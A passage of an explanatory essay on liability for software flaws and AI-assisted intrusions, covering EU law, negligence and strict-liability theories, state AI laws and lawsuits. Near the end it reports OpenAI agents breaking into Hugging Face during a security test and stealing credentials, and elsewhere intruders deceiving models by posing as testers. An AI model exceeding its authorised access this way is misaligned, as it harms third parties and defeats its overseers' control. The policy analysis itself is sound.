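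Few projects have a staff like Mozilla's. Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and published the results in May 2026.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| The model rated as high or critical severity | 6,202 |
| People had reviewed | 1,752 |
| Reviewers confirmed as genuine | 1,587 |
| Reviewers also confirmed as high or critical severity | 1,094 |
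| Anthropic had reported to maintainers, with a high or critical rating | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched | 75 |

About 91 per cent of the reviewed flaws the model found were genuine, but maintainers had repaired only 14 per cent of those that Anthropic had reported to them. Repairs took about two weeks on average, but this probably understates the usual delay because the harder repairs were unfinished. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

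AI can write repairs too. In the 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, an American defence research agency, automated systems found 54 of 70 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43. Repairs took about 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. Someone still has to check that a repair doesn't break anything else, which takes longer in software that millions of people use in different ways.

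A patch also helps attackers, because they can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model turned one published Linux flaw into a working attack in under a day, for less than $2,000. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found that the average time from a patch's release to the first known exploitation had already fallen from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. That average excludes flaws that attackers exploited before a patch existed.

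Customers are often slow to install security updates. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organisations had fully repaired only about 54 per cent of the flaws it examined in devices such as firewalls and remote-access systems over the year, and took a median of 32 days to do so. An attacker with AI could therefore have weeks to attack customers who have not yet installed an update.

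### Would liability speed up patching?

Pressure can make software companies release patches sooner. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that public disclosure of a flaw made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given time. Disclosure threatens a company's sales and reputation, and liability would add a direct cost. But customers are protected only after they install the patch.

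Suppose *N* customers use a product. Attackers break into a share *a* of them each day before the patch and a share *b* each day afterwards, until they install it. If the maker takes *r* days to release the patch and customers take *i* days to install it, the expected number of break-ins is roughly

*N(ar + bi)*.

Suppose there are 10,000 customers, and each one's daily chance of a break-in is one in 10,000 before the patch (*a*) and one in 1,000 afterwards (*b*), because the patch reveals the flaw. If the maker takes 30 days to release the patch and customers take 40 to install it, attackers break into about 30 customers before the release and 400 afterwards. Halving the maker's time prevents only 15 break-ins, while halving the customers' time prevents about 200. The maker's speed would matter more if attackers often found the flaw first, which AI makes more likely.

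Customers already bear most losses from an attack and still take weeks to update, often because they have to test the patch or interrupt their work. Making the software company liable could help more if it encouraged automatic updates and software that customers can update without stopping work. But if companies were penalised only for delay, they might rush updates. CrowdStrike's faulty update reached millions of computers because customers received it quickly, so software makers also need a reason to test updates and release them in stages.

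AI could strengthen liability claims by making it harder to excuse a missed flaw. The Product Liability Directive generally lets a maker escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The AI model Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, in a series of runs that cost less than $20,000 in total. Results like this will make it difficult for a large company to argue that nobody could have discovered a similar flaw in its own product.

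A rule that punishes makers only for known flaws could discourage them from looking for flaws. A company that scans its product and finds 500 flaws would have to deal with them, while a competitor that never looks would not. The Cyber Resilience Act partly avoids this problem by also requiring effective and regular security tests. Regulators will have to decide whether a test without AI is still effective when attackers use AI to look for the same flaws.

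### Open-source developers, cost and small suppliers

Critics of software liability worry that it would drive away the volunteers who write much of the code inside commercial products. Two European Union laws largely protect these volunteers. The *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) excludes open-source software that its makers do not monetise, and people who contribute code to projects they are not responsible for. Accepting donations without intending to make a profit does not make a project commercial. The Product Liability Directive similarly excludes free software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product can be liable for the software's defects.

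Foundations and companies that provide sustained support for open-source software intended for commercial use have lighter duties as "stewards". They must report exploited flaws to the extent that they are involved in development, according to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), but the Cyber Resilience Act does not let regulators fine them. From December 2027, a manufacturer that fixes a flaw in an open-source component must also share the fix with whoever maintains the component.

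This puts the duty on companies that earn money from the software, but volunteers may still have to deal with more reports. In January 2026 curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws after receiving too many worthless reports, many of them written with AI. Volunteers don't gain time to fix flaws when companies become liable, so companies that want faster repairs will probably have to send tested patches or pay maintainers.

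Industry groups object to the cost. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), which represents technology companies, criticises heavy compliance burdens and unrealistic deadlines for technical standards. The German industry federation BDI wants the EU to exempt non-critical products (Dose, Halada and colleagues, *digital fitness check*). This would save money on products that can do little harm on their own, but the EU covers them partly because attackers can use them to reach important devices on the same network. Most of the Act's requirements do not yet apply, so nobody can measure whether they prevent enough harm to justify their cost.

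Small suppliers may not be ready. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a 2026 survey by two open-source organisations, which found that 66 per cent of software producers were unfamiliar with the Cyber Resilience Act. Greenbone sells security software and benefits from the alarm, but the finding suggests that many makers will miss deadlines because they do not know the rules. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* announced guidance in July 2026 with 67 practical examples and particular attention to smaller firms. The Act also exempts small firms from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. Under the Product Liability Directive, a small maker of a software component can agree with its business customer that the customer will not pass a victim's claim back to it.

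Small contractors raise a different problem, because liability cannot cost a firm more than it has. In the help desk example, a contractor with $10 million in assets would have no more financial reason to check callers under unlimited liability than under a $10 million cap. Its client could require it to carry more insurance, or use software that blocks password resets until agents have verified the caller.

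## Liability of AI developers for intrusions by their users

Suppose an intruder subscribes to an AI model, uses it to break into a furniture factory's network and halts production for a week, at a cost of $10 million. He lives abroad and has no assets that a court can reach, so the factory considers suing the company that developed the model and ran it for him. Under current American law the factory would probably lose, mainly because its loss is purely financial and it would struggle to prove that different conduct by the developer would have prevented it. Some legal scholars want developers to pay damages without proof of carelessness. State legislatures have so far preferred to make the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, requirements that do not compensate victims.

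### Duty and breach

The factory's most natural claim is negligence. Ramakrishnan's 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* defends negligence as the main basis for suing AI developers because it is flexible and takes account of a model's benefits to other people.

The factory must first show that the developer owed it a duty of care. According to Lawfare, developers owe a general duty to anyone their activities foreseeably endanger, but it covers injury to people and damage to property, and the duties for other kinds of harm are narrower. The economic loss rule, which also protects software makers, would therefore probably defeat the factory's claim unless the intruder had damaged its machines. A patient injured when an attack disabled a hospital's equipment would have a better chance. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty to financial and emotional harm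 when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong, which seems to include breaking into a network.

The factory must also prove a breach, meaning that the developer took too little care. It might show that the developer ignored an account that was plainly attacking one company after another. But outsiders seldom know what a developer saw or did. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) warn in *Catastrophic Liability* that secrecy about testing and safety measures makes liability hard to establish. To address this, Ramakrishnan proposes letting a jury infer carelessness from the model's behaviour if it closely resembles a crime or clearly falls short of legitimate safety expectations. That inference is easier to justify when an AI agent attacks someone on its own initiative than when a user has lied to it. For example, the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign posed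 as security testers, which might also have fooled a human consultant.

### Causation and the intruder's crime

Next, the factory must show that it would probably have escaped the attack if the developer had been careful. The developer will reply that the intruder would have switched to another model.

Suppose 100 companies suffer break-ins after a developer carelessly leaves the intruders' accounts open, and 60 of the intruders would have succeeded anyway. If nobody can tell which 60, there is a 40 per cent chance that closing the account would have protected any given victim. Civil courts generally require more than 50 per cent, so all 100 victims lose their claims, although the carelessness caused 40 break-ins. If 40 of the intruders would have succeeded anyway, all 100 victims win and the developer pays for 40 break-ins it didn't cause. Courts have sometimes awarded a proportion of the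 loss instead, mostly in medical cases.

The intruder's crime does not automatically excuse the developer. American courts often hold a defendant responsible for someone else's crime if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A developer can hardly call hacking unforeseeable in general, since Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists cyber offence among the threats the company assesses, but it can argue that it had no reason to suspect a particular user. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has made that argument in a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, denying that it could have known the gunman's plans or had a duty to warn anyone. OpenAI has also invoked free speech, a defence that a victim's widow disputes, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

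Even if its claim succeeds, the factory might recover little. Suppose a jury attributes 70 per cent of the $10 million loss to the intruder, 20 per cent to the factory for leaving a server unpatched and 10 per cent to the developer. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the factory gets $1 million from the developer. If the developer must also cover the intruder's share, the factory gets $8 million.

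### Is a model a product?

Product liability would spare the factory some of this proof, but only if a court treats the model as a product. The traditional American definition covers tangible goods. In 2025, however, a federal judge in Florida let product claims over a teenager's suicide proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI, to the extent that the claims concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. Ramakrishnan identifies several activities that product law may not cover, including giving a model away or using it only inside the company.

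Liability also depends on the type of defect. A seller is strictly liable for a manufacturing defect, where an item departs from its intended design. For a design defect, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer, which is close to asking whether the seller was negligent. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that inadequate training data should count as a manufacturing defect. That might help someone harmed by a model's mistake, but a model that writes working attack code has usually learned its training data well. The economic loss rule also applies to product claims, so it would be an obstacle for the factory here too.

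### The case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants strict liability to apply to the most advanced AI. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, activities to which American law already applies strict liability. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he argues that courts can apply strict liability more easily than a negligence rule and that it gives developers more reason to look for new safety methods, two points that Shavell makes about strict liability in general.

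Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, applies the doctrine of ultrahazardous activities to intrusions. He suggests that the company hosting a model and the person using it could each be liable for the full harm. He concedes that the doctrine has traditionally covered physical injury and property damage, not stolen data or money. Courts also usually reserve it for uncommon activities. Few companies train frontier models, but using them is now common.

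Weil's most unusual proposal concerns disasters too large for any company to pay for. Because a bankrupt developer cannot compensate anyone, he would charge it earlier, when its system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. Compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of that risk is

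*0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion*,

so each participant would receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

The award would be 200 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court has said that few awards above nine times the compensation are constitutional. It would also be a windfall for the 100 participants, although Weil's earlier paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), suggests diverting part of such awards to an AI safety fund. The award would deter developers enough only if risky systems reliably caused smaller accidents first. If just one in ten did, developers would expect to pay $200 million for each $2 billion risk. Weil acknowledges that his approach works poorly when smaller accidents are unlikely to come first.

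He would also require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous abilities. A developer could release a model only if it convinced an insurer that the model was safe enough or raised the money to cover the risk itself.

### Objections to strict liability

Even under strict liability, the factory would have to prove which model the intruder used. Its records may show stolen passwords and strange commands, but not what wrote the commands. The evidence is mostly in the developer's logs, and the intruder may have used several models. Trout and colleagues recommend keeping records of a model's inputs, outputs and actions so that investigators can reconstruct an incident, but investigators would first need to know which developer to ask.

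If the intruder ran an open-weight model, which anyone can download, there may be no logs to request. Nobody supervises how such a model is used, and its developer cannot close the intruder's account. Weil thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists built a bioweapon with a modified version of its open Llama 4 model, but he accepts that open models may need direct regulation. Strict liability for hosted models alone would give criminals another reason to use downloaded ones. Extending it to open models might stop large American companies from publishing them, but would hardly affect a developer with no assets in the United States.

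Another difficulty is that some losses may be too large to insure. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed for four nonprofits against five AI developers, cites Anthropic's November 2026 share registration statement, in which the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This limit matters if one model helps intruders attack thousands of companies at once, but it is no reason to excuse a large developer from a $10 million claim. Trout and colleagues suggest that developers could insure one another through a jointly owned insurer, as nuclear power companies do.

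The strongest objection to liability is that it could deter useful security work, because finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit. Suppose a model's security features earn the developer $20 million a year in profit, save customers a further $200 million and help intruders cause $50 million of harm. The net benefit to society is $170 million. Under strict liability the developer would lose $30 million a year by offering the features, so it would withdraw them or charge more. Under a negligence rule it could keep selling them if it took reasonable care. Weil proposes subsidising the benefits separately instead of letting developers pass on the harm. That would work if governments could measure the benefits, but prevented attacks are hard to count.

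### What state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes similar duties, with a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds annual independent audits from 2028.

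None of the three state laws sets up compensation for a hacked company. California and New York leave it to their attorneys general to enforce developers' safety duties, and Illinois appears to do the same. The factory's loss would probably not lead to a report in California, because SB 53 mainly addresses incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. Its provision on cyberattacks covers models acting without meaningful human oversight, so it might not apply to an intruder who directed the model closely.

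The laws could still help a victim indirectly. If a developer publishes a promise to monitor for hacking and then breaks it, a plaintiff can use that as evidence of carelessness. California's incident reports are less useful to plaintiffs because the state exempts them from its public records law. A duty to notify the target of an attack would help more, since the victim could learn which model the intruder had used.

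But liability can discourage developers from discovering and disclosing such facts. Ramakrishnan expects developers who fear lawsuits to investigate new risks less and reveal less about them, which he considers especially harmful because society relies on developers to find those risks. He therefore wants government bodies or independent experts to check their work. A legislature could also require notification but prevent victims from using the notice itself in court. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act similarly says that reporting a flaw does not in itself increase liability.

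### Proposals in Brussels and Washington

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make negligence claims easier to prove. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and sometimes presume that a company's fault had caused a system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have done little for the factory, which would still have had to prove fault and identify the model. The EU's new Product Liability Directive does not help the factory either, because it compensates only individuals.

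The AI LEAD Act, introduced in the US Congress in September 2025 by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let people bring federal product liability claims against AI developers. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead protect developers from some suits over professionals' use of AI if the developers publish certain technical information. Like the bills on payment scams, both will lapse if they do not pass by early January 2027.

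A federal law could also override state negligence claims. Although it would benefit from immunity, Anthropic (2026) has proposed that federal rules should leave these claims alone and that complying with the rules should not give a developer immunity.

### The suits against OpenAI

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the eight suits mainly accuse the company of advertising ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful, particularly to children. The alleged harms include encouraging suicide and giving dangerous medical advice.

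These cases will test whether a developer must answer for harm to its users, but an intrusion claim would be harder because the factory never used the model or relied on its advertising, its loss is financial, and a criminal carried out the intrusion. States suing over deceptive advertising can also focus on what the company said, without proving how each person was hurt.

Private suits over violent crimes are a closer comparison. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, reports 30 new suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account months earlier but had not told the police. If courts decide that a ban shows the developer knew enough to warn someone, a company hacked by a banned user could make the same argument. But the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs are suing over deaths and injuries, so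 a victory would not remove the obstacle to purely financial claims.

Some of the state complaints also mention hacking, as Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports, and Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The complaints follow a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A nonprofit legal group sued OpenAI in September, alleging that roughly 700 agents took part during a security test, stole login details and reached parts of Hugging Face's live systems, according to ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The group wants a court order to prevent a repeat, and OpenAI calls the case meritless, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

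Hugging Face would have a much easier claim than the factory, because there was no criminal user to blame and no doubt about whose agents were responsible. But even if a court held OpenAI liable for its own agents, the ruling would not settle who pays when a customer directs the attack.

### Monitoring, bans and restricted access

A developer that runs its own model can search for signs of hacking across many accounts, ban the users responsible and warn their targets. It may notice a pattern that no single victim could see, much as a bank can see many strangers paying into one mule account. In October 2025, OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks since early 2024.

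Such totals show that monitoring finds criminals, but they don't measure how much crime it prevents, because banned users may open new accounts or switch models. Bans can also come late. In August 2025 Anthropic reported banning a criminal who had already used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. It also detected the espionage campaign only after the group had entered a handful of networks. Monitoring produces false alarms too, because an honest security tester and an intruder may make nearly identical requests. A wrongly blocked tester loses time or access, but the developer loses at most a customer, so strict liability would tend to make developers block too much.

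Developers can act earlier by restricting access to their models. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it first to organisations that maintain critical infrastructure, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Trout and colleagues report that Mozilla, one of the recipients, shipped 423 security fixes for Firefox that month, compared with 258 in all of 2025. This is good evidence that defenders can make use of early access, although nobody knows how many attacks it prevented.

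Checking who may use a powerful model also creates a record of its users, which could help a victim prove a claim. But restrictions can exclude small companies and independent researchers who would use the model for defence. Restrictions also lose much of their value once another developer releases a comparable model without them, especially one that people can download. Defenders then lose their head start, and organisations that haven't installed the repairs are exposed to attackers with the same abilities.
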